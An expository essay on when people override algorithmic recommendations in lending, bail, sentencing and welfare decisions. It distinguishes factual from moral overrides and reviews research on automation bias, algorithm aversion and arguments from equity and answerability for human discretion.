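# Human override and correction of algorithmic recommendations on moral grounds

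## Algorithmic recommendations and how people correct them

Human override means deciding a case differently from how software proposed. Courts, welfare offices, lenders, employers and hospitals use programs that turn records about a person into a proposed course of action, and they often let an employee reject the proposal. Employees reject some proposals because they believe the software has the facts wrong, and others because they believe acting on the proposal would be wrong even if the facts are right. Moral refusals are harder to define and count, but employees make them in the same offices and on the same screens as ordinary corrections.

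A recommendation is an algorithm's proposal of what to do in a case, such as detaining a defendant or refusing a loan. A prediction is a claim about what will happen. A risk score is a number that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a bad outcome. People confuse the three, partly because the word "algorithm" covers programs that produce any of them, as Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*. The difference between predicting and recommending matters a lot for overrides.

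### One loan, from data to recommendation

Suppose Dana Reyes asks a bank for $10,000 to replace the car she drives to work. The bank's software starts with data from her application (income, years in her job, whether she rents) and a credit bureau's record of her past borrowing. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, wrote for its examiners in 2007, describes the usual next step, in which a scoring model assigns points to each item and adds them up. Dana's total, her risk score, is 612. As with familiar US credit scores, a higher number means a lower risk. About 14 in 100 past borrowers with scores near 612 stopped paying, so Dana's predicted chance of default is 14 percent.

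Nothing so far tells the bank what to do. For that, somebody has to choose a cut-off. Say the bank earns $1,200 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $8,800 on one that goes bad. If *p* is the chance of default, lending pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × 1,200 > *p* × 8,800,

which works out to *p* < 0.12. On this bank's scale a 12 percent risk corresponds to a score of 620, so managers set the cut-off there. A loan to Dana would lose $200 on average. The software compares 612 with 620 and displays "decline".

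The 14 percent prediction is a claim about the world and can be true or false. The 12 percent cut-off depends on what the bank chose to count, which here was only its own profit and loss. If the bank had also counted what Dana loses when she can't get to work, the cut-off would be different, and the same prediction might have led to "approve". The FDIC likewise treats cut-offs as something each bank sets according to its own appetite for risk.

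A person can step in at any of these stages. A clerk can fix the data, which might be necessary if a lender never reports a customer's credit limit. According to the FDIC chapter, the scoring model may then use her highest past balance instead, which can make her look closer to her limit than she is and lower her score. An analyst can compare predicted with actual defaults and find that the model is out of date. Managers can move the cut-off. Finally, a loan officer who sees "decline" can disagree.

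That loan officer is the reviewer, the person who can accept, reject or change a recommendation before or after it takes effect. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Adherence is the share of recommendations that reviewers follow. It is easy to measure but also easy to misread, since a bank could have 95 percent adherence because its software is excellent or because its officers are inattentive.

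### What a reviewer can do

Dana's loan officer has more options than yes and no:

- Accept the recommendation and send the refusal.
- Reject it and approve the loan as Dana requested it.
- Modify it, for example by lending $6,000 or asking for a co-signer.
- Escalate the file to somebody with more authority or more time.
- Alter the inputs, that is, change the data on Dana and run the score again.

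Altering the inputs is good practice when Dana's file contains an error, but it also lets an officer steer the software toward the answer the officer wants. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a lender that based its loans on recorded data alone and rewarded officers for volume. The officers increasingly ran several scoring trials on an application to get it over the cut-off. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), covers almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications and describes the manipulation as widespread.

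Those officers had financial motives. But an officer who felt that refusing Dana would be unjust could do the same, and the bank's records would show that the officer followed an "approve" recommendation. Adherence figures can therefore miss overrides entirely, and probably miss the ones whose reasons an officer would rather not write down.

The officer's decision doesn't change the software, so the next applicant with a score of 612 gets the same recommendation. Changing the outcome of one case without changing the software is case-level correction. Rule-level correction changes the algorithm's goal, limits or permitted uses, and so changes all later cases. The FDIC describes a routine version of rule-level correction at some banks that use two scores, each with its own cut-off. Applicants who pass one and fail the other land in a "gray area". The bank tracks how often each combination of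 scores leads to losses and then adjusts the cut-offs.

The two levels can inform each other. The FDIC expects managers to review how overrides turn out, and if loans that officers approved against the software keep getting repaid, the cut-off is probably too strict. Overrides that reject applicants the software approved are much less informative, because the bank never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. Repayment records are also useful only for judging overrides about facts, and can't show whether it was right to lend to Dana out of fairness.

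Withdrawal, in which the bank stops using the score, is more drastic than either. Somebody or something else still has to decide Dana's application, usually a person working without the score. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well that person judges applications.

It also matters whether the officer reviews the file before the decision goes out or only on appeal. If the officer reviews it beforehand, Dana doesn't have to do anything, and the officer can catch mistaken approvals as well as mistaken refusals. Review on appeal happens only if somebody complains. Nobody appeals against a loan that the bank should have refused, and applicants who don't know they can appeal never reach the reviewer. But an appeal lets Dana bring facts that weren't in any database, and the reviewer can spend an hour on her case because most cases are never appealed. Some laws require human review of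 automated decisions, though people disagree about what counts as review.

### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

The question of when to depart from a formula predates this software. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations: clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information mentally, and statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. In the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, the formulas did as well as the experts or better. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made the case again in 1989 with much more evidence. According to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a 2000 review that pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior found that formulas outperformed experts by 10 percent on average.

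Meehl did allow for exceptions. In his well-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible forecaster would override the formula. Broken legs are too rare for their weight to be estimated from data on past cinema visits, and their effect is obvious without data. Dana's equivalent might be a letter showing that she inherited $50,000 last week.

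Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and reverse more correct predictions than wrong ones. If a formula gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, a reviewer who overrides ten of them at random will turn about eight right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones. To break even, the reviewer has to pick out cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, when overall it is wrong one time in five. A more accurate formula makes this harder.

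Reviewers seem able to be that selective mostly when they have information the formula lacks. An officer who has talked to Dana might manage it, but one who has read only the credit file that went into the score probably can't.

All of this is about accuracy. A broken leg justifies an override by showing that the prediction is false. That reason is unavailable when Dana really is a 14 percent risk and refusing her would still be wrong. A researcher who scores people by how often their forecasts come true cannot count an override in her favor as correct.

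### Too much reliance and too little

Later psychologists looked at what people do when a machine's output is in front of them, and found mistakes in both directions.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that displayed alerts and instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

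The aid failed to display an alert for six events, and students using the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted on six other occasions. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed any of them.

The aid led students into mistakes that they would hardly ever have made alone, but blind faith in it doesn't explain this very well. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They also did better overall with the aid, getting about 89 percent of responses correct, compared with 84 percent without it.

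Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. That is somewhat of a stretch, since the participants were undergraduates using joysticks, but trained pilots have made similar errors. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a 1992 simulator study in which a faulty automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75 percent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those who used a traditional checklist.

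Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. They don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as bias, so if a bank officer makes mistakes because she has only ninety seconds per file, the problem is staffing. They also report that the bias tends to be stronger when a system makes a specific recommendation than when it only supports the user's own analysis. If that carries over to banks, officers will find it harder to resist a screen that shows "decline" than one that shows "14 percent".

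Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people forecast how well MBA students had done, based on their application files. They then chose whether to stake a cash bonus on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some had seen how well the model's forecasts did, some had seen how well their own did, some had seen both and some neither. Across the three studies that used this task, human forecasts contained 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's. Yet people who had seen the model perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Seeing their own larger errors did not put them off their own judgment in the same way. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and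 Massey, 2016), a follow-up, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

Other researchers began to cite the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. It doesn't show that. Participants who had not seen the model at work chose it more often than they chose the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, noted. Their own experiments measured how far people move toward a piece of advice:

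weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues named this preference algorithm appreciation. It shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

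These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues offered an all-or-nothing choice, and aversion appeared after people had seen the model fail. Logg and colleagues measured small shifts toward advice when people could not see its track record, and Skitka's students were doing several tasks at once. The same loan officer could plausibly rely on the score in the first month and stop trusting it after one bad loan.

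Whether rejecting an algorithm is a mistake depends on what the algorithm is for. Sunstein and Gaffe say that algorithm aversion looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm does better than people at an identifiable goal, and they list moral qualms among its causes. But Dana's bank did not include her job in its goal. An officer who approves her loan because of her job will look averse to the algorithm in the data, but may well be right.

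None of these experiments could distinguish that officer from one who just dislikes the software, because the participants were guessing facts or watching gauges, not deciding people's cases. Distinguishing them requires an account of what makes an override moral. That account is also needed to judge how well people make moral overrides in real cases, and whether they can keep making them as software handles more decisions, faster and with fewer people watching.

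## What makes an override a moral one

Suppose four loan officers each approve Dana Reyes's application against the software's advice. Ana has seen a letter showing that Dana just inherited $50,000. Ben thinks it would be wrong for Dana to lose her job over an expected loss of $200. Carla finds that the bank promised Dana the loan in writing last month. Dev approves it because Dana goes to his church. The bank's log has the same entry for all four, with the recommendation "decline" and the decision "approve".

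Ana made a factual override, because she thinks the prediction is mistaken. Ben and Carla made moral overrides, because they think refusing Dana would be wrong even if her risk really is 14 percent. Dev has neither kind of reason, only a preference for his own people.

### Four reasons for the same decision

A factual override depends on the reviewer's belief about the prediction, so you can usually identify one by asking whether she would still depart from the recommendation if she learned that the prediction was right. Ana wouldn't, so her override is factual.

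It is harder to tell whether an override is moral when one fact supports two objections. Kentucky's pretrial tool treated people without a permanent address as high risk, according to The Intercept (2020). A local manager at the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who can't afford it, said that her homeless clients did return to court with the organization's help. A judge who releases a homeless man because she believes the charity will get him to court is correcting the prediction. If she releases him because she believes nobody should be jailed for being poor, she is making a moral override, and better data on homeless defendants wouldn't change her mind. Many judges probably believe both and couldn't say which belief alone would have led them to release him.

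Ben was motivated by an omitted objective, one that legitimately matters to the decision but that the algorithm was not built to pursue. Other objectives can outweigh it, so if the expected loss were $5,000, Ben might refuse the loan and feel sorry about it.

An override is moral only if the reviewer thinks that following the recommendation would be wrong. Serving an objective that the software ignored is not enough. For example, an officer might approve Dana's loan because her employer is a large client of the bank. That is a legitimate commercial aim, but refusing Dana would only have been bad for business.

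It can also be unclear whether an objective is legitimate. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that American judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they seem less to blame for their crimes. Bail law is narrower. In the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, bail judges may consider a defendant's characteristics only insofar as they bear on the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. So going easy on a 19-year-old because he is less to blame is a legitimate objective at sentencing but, legally, an illegitimate one at the bail hearing. A bail judge who does so might still be morally right, but she would be disagreeing with the law as well as the software.

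Carla acted on a constraint. A constraint, such as a right or a promise, rules an act out instead of being weighed against other considerations. Raising the expected loss is a decent way to tell whether someone is acting on a constraint. At $5,000, Ben accepts the recommendation not to lend, but Carla still lends.

The promise differs from Ben's concern in what the bank owes Dana if it refuses her the loan, even though most promises can be outweighed. Carla would presumably break this one if the loan would bankrupt the bank, and a skeptic could say that the promise was therefore just a very heavy objective. But if the bank justifiably breaks its promise, it owes Dana an apology and perhaps compensation, whereas it owes her nothing if her need for a car simply weighs too little.

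Some constraints apply to many cases. Suppose a judge believes that the state violates a person's rights whenever it lengthens a sentence because of crimes the person might commit. Her objection covers every prison recommendation that depends on a risk score. Overriding these recommendations one at a time is a strange remedy, since she wants the rule itself corrected or withdrawn.

Finally, a reviewer may override out of prejudice or fear of blame. Dev's favoritism belongs in this group, and so does hostility. The Intercept reported that Kentucky judges were more likely to override moderate scores and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. As for blame, many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for the judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. A low risk score might protect a lenient judge from that backlash. The two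 economists call this idea the "Willie Horton hypothesis," after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s.

Fear of blame can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate concern. Suppose a judge sends a notorious defendant to prison because public outrage over a release would lead politicians to abolish a program that keeps hundreds of other people out. The judge may be acting out of cowardice or to protect the program, which is a good objective. It would help to know whether the judge would do the same if a colleague were going to take all the blame, but even the judge may not know.

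### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple model of sentencing makes these differences more exact. Suppose a judge sends a defendant to prison if

*pH* + *Rc* > *K*.

Here *p* is the risk of reoffending and *H* is the harm that reoffending would do. Culpability, *c*, runs from 0 to 1, and *R* is the weight the judge gives it. *K* is the cost of prison, including the cost to the defendant and the defendant's family. Let *H* = 100, *R* = 30 and *K* = 50. All of these numbers are invented, and so are the two defendants:

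| Defendant | Risk (*p*) | Culpability (*c*) | *pH* | *Rc* | Total | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older man | 0.25 | 1 | 25 | 30 | 55 | Prison |
| Younger man | 0.40 | 0.2 | 40 | 6 | 46 | Diversion (a sentence outside prison) |

Suppose the judge also has a tool that recommends prison for anyone whose risk is above 0.30, a cut-off officials chose to keep a certain share of offenders out of prison. The tool recommends diversion for the older man and prison for the younger one. The judge accepts both of the tool's risk predictions but overrides both recommendations. Judged on prediction alone, both overrides would count as mistakes, because she imprisoned the safer man and let the more dangerous one go.

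Rearranging the inequality shows what she did. She imprisons a defendant if

*p* > (*K* − *Rc*) / *H*,

which gives a cut-off of 0.20 for the older man and 0.44 for the younger one. No single cut-off could reproduce her decisions, because any cut-off low enough to imprison a man at 0.25 also imprisons a man at 0.40.

It isn't obvious that the judge is right. If she gave culpability no weight, the totals would be 25 and 40, and neither man would go to prison. The older man goes to prison because of how much blame he deserves, and a reader who finds that too harsh disagrees with her about *R*. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle the disagreement. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) identifies an assumption behind court risk scores that has this problem: that a system for predicting facts is suitable for supporting normative judgments about bail and sentencing.

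The other reasons for overriding change different parts of the model. A factual override changes *p*. Another omitted objective might change *K*, which can vary from person to person. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, argues that the costs and benefits of detention differ so much between defendants that detaining people on risk alone can leave society worse off. If the older man looks after a disabled wife, his *K* might be 60 instead of 50, and his total of 55 would no longer be enough.

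A constraint doesn't go into the sum. If a prosecutor promised the older man he would avoid prison in return for testimony, it doesn't matter whether his total is 55 or 85.

A judge who fears blame counts something she shouldn't. Suppose she adds 20*p* for the damage to her career if the defendant reoffends. The younger man's total rises by 8, to 54, and she sends him to prison. The tool recommended prison, so her decision is recorded as adherence. A reviewer can agree with the software for bad reasons, and researchers who look only at overrides will miss those cases.

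### When a moral reason looks like a prediction error

Economists call the general problem omitted-payoff bias. If a decision-maker cares about results, or "payoffs", that an algorithm's target leaves out, scoring her and the algorithm on that target makes her look worse than she is.

The term comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three co-authors compared New York City bail judges with a machine-learning algorithm. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by almost a quarter without jailing more people. But some of that gain would be illusory if the judges had goals other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicted.

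Kleinberg and his co-authors tried to rule this out. They chose bail partly because New York asks judges to consider only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. They also considered whether judges might have been accepting more missed court dates in order to prevent violent crime, or trying to limit racial disparities in jail. The algorithm's choices reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and it could achieve its gains while also reducing those disparities.

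The checks are good for objectives that the researchers could name and measure, but less informative about others. Stevenson and Doleac think that reluctance to lock up young people probably affects bail as well as sentencing, whatever bail's official purpose, and that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how badly judges predict.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that a researcher who doesn't know a judge's values cannot establish that the judge predicts badly without further assumptions. If every recorded characteristic of a defendant might affect how bad the judge thinks it is to detain or release that person, then some set of values will make practically any pattern of decisions look sensible. This is true even if the researcher has picked the right outcome to predict, so adding omitted outcomes would not solve the problem.

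The researcher therefore has to assume that some characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not her values. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. The researcher can then check whether the judge misranked defendants by releasing a riskier group than one she detained, when the two groups were alike in every respect that might matter to her values.

In the example of the two invented defendants, the restriction determines whether the judge passes the test. If age cannot affect her values, she fails, because she released a defendant with a 40 percent risk and locked up one with a 25 percent risk. If age can affect them, she passes, because the test compares the younger man only with other young defendants.

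There is a further difficulty, which is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Rambachan uses the fact that New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a given court and shift. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants and 18 of them fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed too, the total can't exceed 28. A stricter judge releases 60 out of 100 comparable defendants, and 12 fail. So at most 16 of the 40 she detained would have failed, which is 40 percent. If she released another group, of the same race and age, in which half failed to appear, she ranked the two groups wrongly. (These numbers are invented as well.)

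Rambachan ran the test on the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who together heard about 243,000 from 2008 to 2013. After a correction for the number of tests, 24 percent of the judges failed if no characteristic could affect their values, and 20 percent failed if race and age both could. When race and the seriousness of the charge could affect their values, 32 percent failed. Letting more characteristics count should make the test easier to pass, so this higher share probably reflects the different grouping of cases in that version of the test. The published version of Rambachan's paper (2024) also puts the share of judges who make systematic prediction mistakes at 20 percent or more.

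So leniency toward the young doesn't explain all of the judges' decisions. About five of the 25 judges made decisions that no weighting of race and age could explain if they were predicting accurately. The test doesn't show that the other 20 predict accurately, because it detects only judges whose rankings are clearly out of order.

A researcher could also wrongly conclude that a judge has mispredicted risk. Suppose the judge releases parents of small children even when they are likely to miss court, and the files don't record whether defendants have children. The researcher would see only that the judge released a risky group and detained a safer one. The judge may have predicted the risk correctly but had another objective, which the data don't record.

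### Why the records don't reveal motives

Angelova and colleagues separate leniency from prediction in another way, by holding the release rate fixed. Suppose the algorithm's cut-off would release 70 percent of defendants and a judge releases 80 percent. They compare her with a version of the algorithm that releases the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. If she overrides only because she prefers to release more people, the defendants she releases will misbehave as often as those the algorithm releases. If she disagrees with the algorithm about who is risky, they will misbehave less often if she predicts better than it does, and more often if she predicts worse.

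This works well for a judge who is simply more lenient or stricter than the cut-off, but badly for one who thinks some people deserve more leniency than others. In the worked example, the judge and the tool each divert one of the two men, but the man she diverts has a 40 percent chance of reoffending and the man the tool diverts has a 25 percent chance. She therefore looks like a worse predictor at the same diversion rate, although she agreed with every prediction. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a correct account of what judges are trying to achieve. They got similar results within groups defined by race, age, education and charge severity, and bail law gives them a fairly clear objective. Sentencing has several purposes, including punishment, so the same comparison would be much less reliable there.

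Even at their best, these methods show only whether some acceptable set of values could explain a judge's decisions, not whether she acted on those values. Suppose most of the young defendants in a county are white. A judge who favors young defendants and one who favors white defendants will produce nearly the same overrides. A researcher could tell the two judges apart by looking at young Black defendants and older white ones, if there are enough of each. That would reveal a pattern over hundreds of cases, but it wouldn't establish the motive in any one of them.

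Fear is harder to detect than race because case files don't record it. Some of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant, out on release, was arrested for a serious violent offense. These judges may have come to overestimate the danger of release, which would make their overrides factual, though poor. They may instead have feared bad publicity for themselves, but the data can't distinguish between the two motives because the resulting detentions look the same.

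This is also a reason to be cautious about training software on past overrides in the hope that it will learn the moral exceptions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a general gap between what algorithms predict and what their designers want from them. A recommender system, for example, predicts clicks, while its designers want to know what people prefer, and people often click mindlessly. An algorithm that predicts overrides would likewise reproduce whatever led to them, since Ben's concern for Dana's job would go into the training data along with Dev's concern for his church.

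### Possible marks of a genuine moral override

Outcomes and logs aren't enough to determine whether an override was made on moral grounds, so it might help to look at the reviewer's reasoning. Three signs of a moral override seem plausible, but each has counterexamples.

One test of a moral override is whether the reviewer could state the reason publicly. A judge would not want to say in open court "I released him because he is white" or "I jailed her to protect my career", so requiring public reasons should discourage both kinds of override. But some good reasons have to stay secret. A judge might divert a defendant who is secretly giving evidence against a gang, and announcing the reason could get the defendant killed. Letting the judge state the reason in a sealed record, or to a senior colleague, would mostly fix this.

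Reasons that sound good but aren't the real ones are harder to deal with. A judge who wants to favor white defendants can cite their youth, a respectable ground for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores, and each lenient sentence could have come with an acceptable explanation. Such an explanation looks suspicious only when somebody notices that the judge doesn't apply it to everyone.

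A second possible mark of a moral override is that it treats like cases alike. If a judge diverts one defendant because he is young, youth should also count for the next defendant of the same age and culpability. But a judge can also be consistent for a bad reason, as when she locks up everyone with even a moderate risk score out of fear for her career.

Moral overrides can also be inconsistent, particularly when somebody changes their mind. Suppose Ben refused applicants like Dana for three years, the last of them only a week ago, then came to think this was unjust and approved her loan. If a moral override had to be consistent with past decisions, this approval could never count as one. He may well owe last week's applicant a second look, but his reason for approving Dana's loan is still a moral one. A deeper problem with the consistency test is that people have to agree on which differences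 matter before they can agree on which cases are alike. Someone who thinks culpability is irrelevant would say that the two defendants in the worked example differ only in risk, and that the judge treated them the wrong way round.

The third mark is that the override doesn't depend on who benefits. Dev's override fails this test, since he wouldn't have approved a stranger's loan. Unfortunately, Carla's seems to fail it too. She approved Dana's loan because the bank had made a promise to Dana, and she would have refused another applicant with the same score and needs.

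Carla can reply that she would do the same for anyone to whom the bank had made that promise. So the test should be whether the reviewer would act the same way if the people changed places and their morally relevant relationships moved with them. But Dev can likewise say that any officer should approve loans for members of the officer's own church. We can reject his reply and accept Carla's only if we already have a view about which relationships justify special treatment. And an officer who overrules the software at random because he dislikes computers would pass the test, since he doesn't care who benefits, even though he has no moral reason for overruling it.

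These marks still help catch bad overrides, especially if reviewers record their reasons at the time and someone later compares those reasons across many cases. Dev would struggle to keep his story consistent across fifty applications.

A reviewer could have all three marks and still decide badly. A judge might sincerely believe that everyone who uses drugs deserves prison, however low the risk of reoffending. He might say so in court and apply the rule to every defendant, including his own nephew. If he rejects a recommendation for diversion because he thinks diversion would be wrong, his override is a moral one by definition, even though most people would consider it a terrible decision.

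## The argument for leaving moral exceptions to people

A bank could forbid its loan officers to depart from the software's recommendations on moral grounds. That would stop Dev from favoring members of his church, but it would also stop Ben and Carla. Defenders of discretion, the authority to depart from a general rule or recommendation in a particular case, think the bank would lose more than it gained. Some say that general rules give the wrong result in cases nobody foresaw. Others say that people harmed by a decision should be able to hold someone accountable for it, or that being judged by a machine is an insult in itself. These arguments support rather different kinds of human involvement, though people often treat them as one.

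### Equity, or correcting a rule that misfires

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws sometimes need correcting because they are written in general terms, while the situations they govern vary endlessly. When a case comes up that the general wording didn't provide for, a judge should say what the legislator "would have said had he been present". Aristotle called this correction equity. He didn't blame the legislator for the gap, which he thought was in the nature of practical life. He compared a good ruling to a builder's flexible lead ruler, which bends to fit the shape of a stone.

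Suppose a welfare office's software recommends stopping payments to anyone who misses two appointments in a row. One recipient, Tomas, missed two because he was in the hospital donating a kidney to his sister. The software's data is accurate, but officials wrote the rule for people who had stopped looking for work, and they would surely have made an exception for Tomas if they had thought of a case like his.

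The argument for letting a clerk make that exception has three premises:

1. Any rule that people write in advance will sometimes give a wrong result in a case they didn't foresee.
2. Somebody should then correct the result in that case.
3. Only a person can recognize such a case and decide it well.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq gives reasons to doubt that many unforeseen cases remain. He points out that an agency that applies a standard thousands of times tends to develop sub-rules covering almost any fact a person could raise. The welfare office, for example, could add hospital stays to its list of excuses. Legislators also sometimes limit the relevant facts on purpose, as with a 50-mile-an-hour speed limit that applies regardless of why the driver is in a hurry.

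But the office will probably add hospital stays only after somebody like Tomas has lost his payments. Next month a claimant might miss two appointments because she is testifying in a murder trial. A longer list of exceptions makes unforeseen cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Even a speed limit looks wrong when the driver has a dying child in the back seat.

An office that lets clerks correct the result in Tomas's case must give them the power to change other results too. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for federal housing assistance. The error was found because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that the value of human review is less obvious than her story suggests, because people with bad claims will appeal too, reviewers can't always tell them from people with good claims, and wealth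 or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merit of the claim.

Human review can create more errors than it corrects. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 housing applicants, 30 of them by mistake. Twenty of those 30 appeal, and so do 180 people whom the software rightly refused. The reviewer grants 80 percent of the good appeals and 10 percent of the bad ones. She corrects 16 wrong refusals but creates 18 wrong approvals, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to 32.

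The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad, though. With these numbers, review does more good than harm as long as a wrong refusal is more than an eighth worse than a wrong approval. Most people would say that leaving an eligible family without a home is worse by much more than that. Huq answers that a benefit given to an undeserving person may come out of what a needy person would have received. How far that narrows the difference depends on the program, so I don't think we can say in general whether this kind of review is worth having.

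Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, gives a different defense of correction, based on individual justice. He describes this as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalizing from them, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. If Tomas has a claim to individual justice, counting errors across the whole office doesn't address it.

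Anyone judging a case probably has to generalize to some extent. The clerk who excuses Tomas relies on the generalization that people recovering from surgery can't come to appointments. A more defensible version of the argument is that the clerk can choose which generalizations matter after seeing the case, whereas the designers had to choose beforehand. Binns also accepts that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and nondiscrimination, and that applying human judgment unevenly, as an office does if it reviews only appeals, can itself create inequities.

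Equity also covers only some moral overrides. It covers Tomas's clerk, who is carrying out what the rule was meant to do. Ben thinks the bank should care whether Dana loses her job, but the managers may have considered borrowers' jobs and decided not to count them. If so, Ben has no oversight to correct. He would have to argue that the managers were wrong and that he shouldn't carry out a wrong decision. That is a claim of conscience, which needs its own defense.

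### Can software recognize an exception?

The claim that only a person can handle exceptions used to be the safest part of the argument. Solove and Matsumi (2024) hold that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Even Huq (2020), who rejects a general right to a human decision, saw no reason to expect machine learning to handle decisions with an ethical element in the foreseeable future.

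Huq was writing about programs that predict an outcome from a set of recorded data. Such a program can't account for Tomas's kidney donation if no field in the file records it. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer in prose. Given Tomas's letter and a statement of the rule's purpose, a current model can do something close to what Aristotle asked of a judge: point out that the rule wasn't meant for people like Tomas, propose an exception, and give the arguments against making one.

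So recent models weaken the argument from equity. They leave its first two premises untouched, but it is no longer plausible that only people can recognize an exception, at least when the case is as easy as this one. There are still reasons to be careful. If every welfare office in a country uses the same model, a misjudgment about organ donors will affect all of them, while a thousand clerks will at least make different mistakes. Claimants may learn which phrases in a letter get results. And a model that discusses exceptions well in conversation might still grant the wrong ones when it has to decide.

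All of these are reasons to test a model before giving it the power to make exceptions, and to allow appeals afterward. None of them shows that a clerk would do better. They also don't settle who should have the authority to say that a rule doesn't apply, which depends less on skill than on who will be accountable for the result.

### Somebody to answer for the decision

Suppose the software handles exceptions well but stops someone's payments by mistake, and she can't pay her rent. According to the argument from answerability, the office owes her somebody who can give reasons for the decision and take responsibility for it, and because software can't do this, a person must have real control over the decision.

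Huq doubts that the state generally owes people reasons. Police stop people on the street, trial judges overrule objections, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, often without explaining themselves. He also thinks automated decisions have reasons behind them, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. The first point shows that governments often fail to give reasons, but a defender of answerability can say they ought to do better when somebody's income or freedom is at stake. The second point is more persuasive, because a claimant may learn more from a published rule with a published purpose than from two sentences by a tired official.

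People may also overrate the explanations they get from one another. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more transparency from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

Responsibility for a machine's decisions is harder to settle in advance than the reasons for them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could know how it would behave and could control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Its makers and operators then meet neither condition, so it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine.

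For most scoring software, the gap is smaller than this suggests. The managers of Dana's bank chose to count only profit and set the cut-off at 620, and they can answer for both choices. But they can't say that they considered Dana. An analyst who picked the training data five years ago has never heard of her, and each of the dozen people involved can plausibly blame the other eleven. The bank can still pay compensation, which may be enough for a wrongly refused loan but seems less adequate for a wrongful year in jail.

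In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to close the gap. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does.

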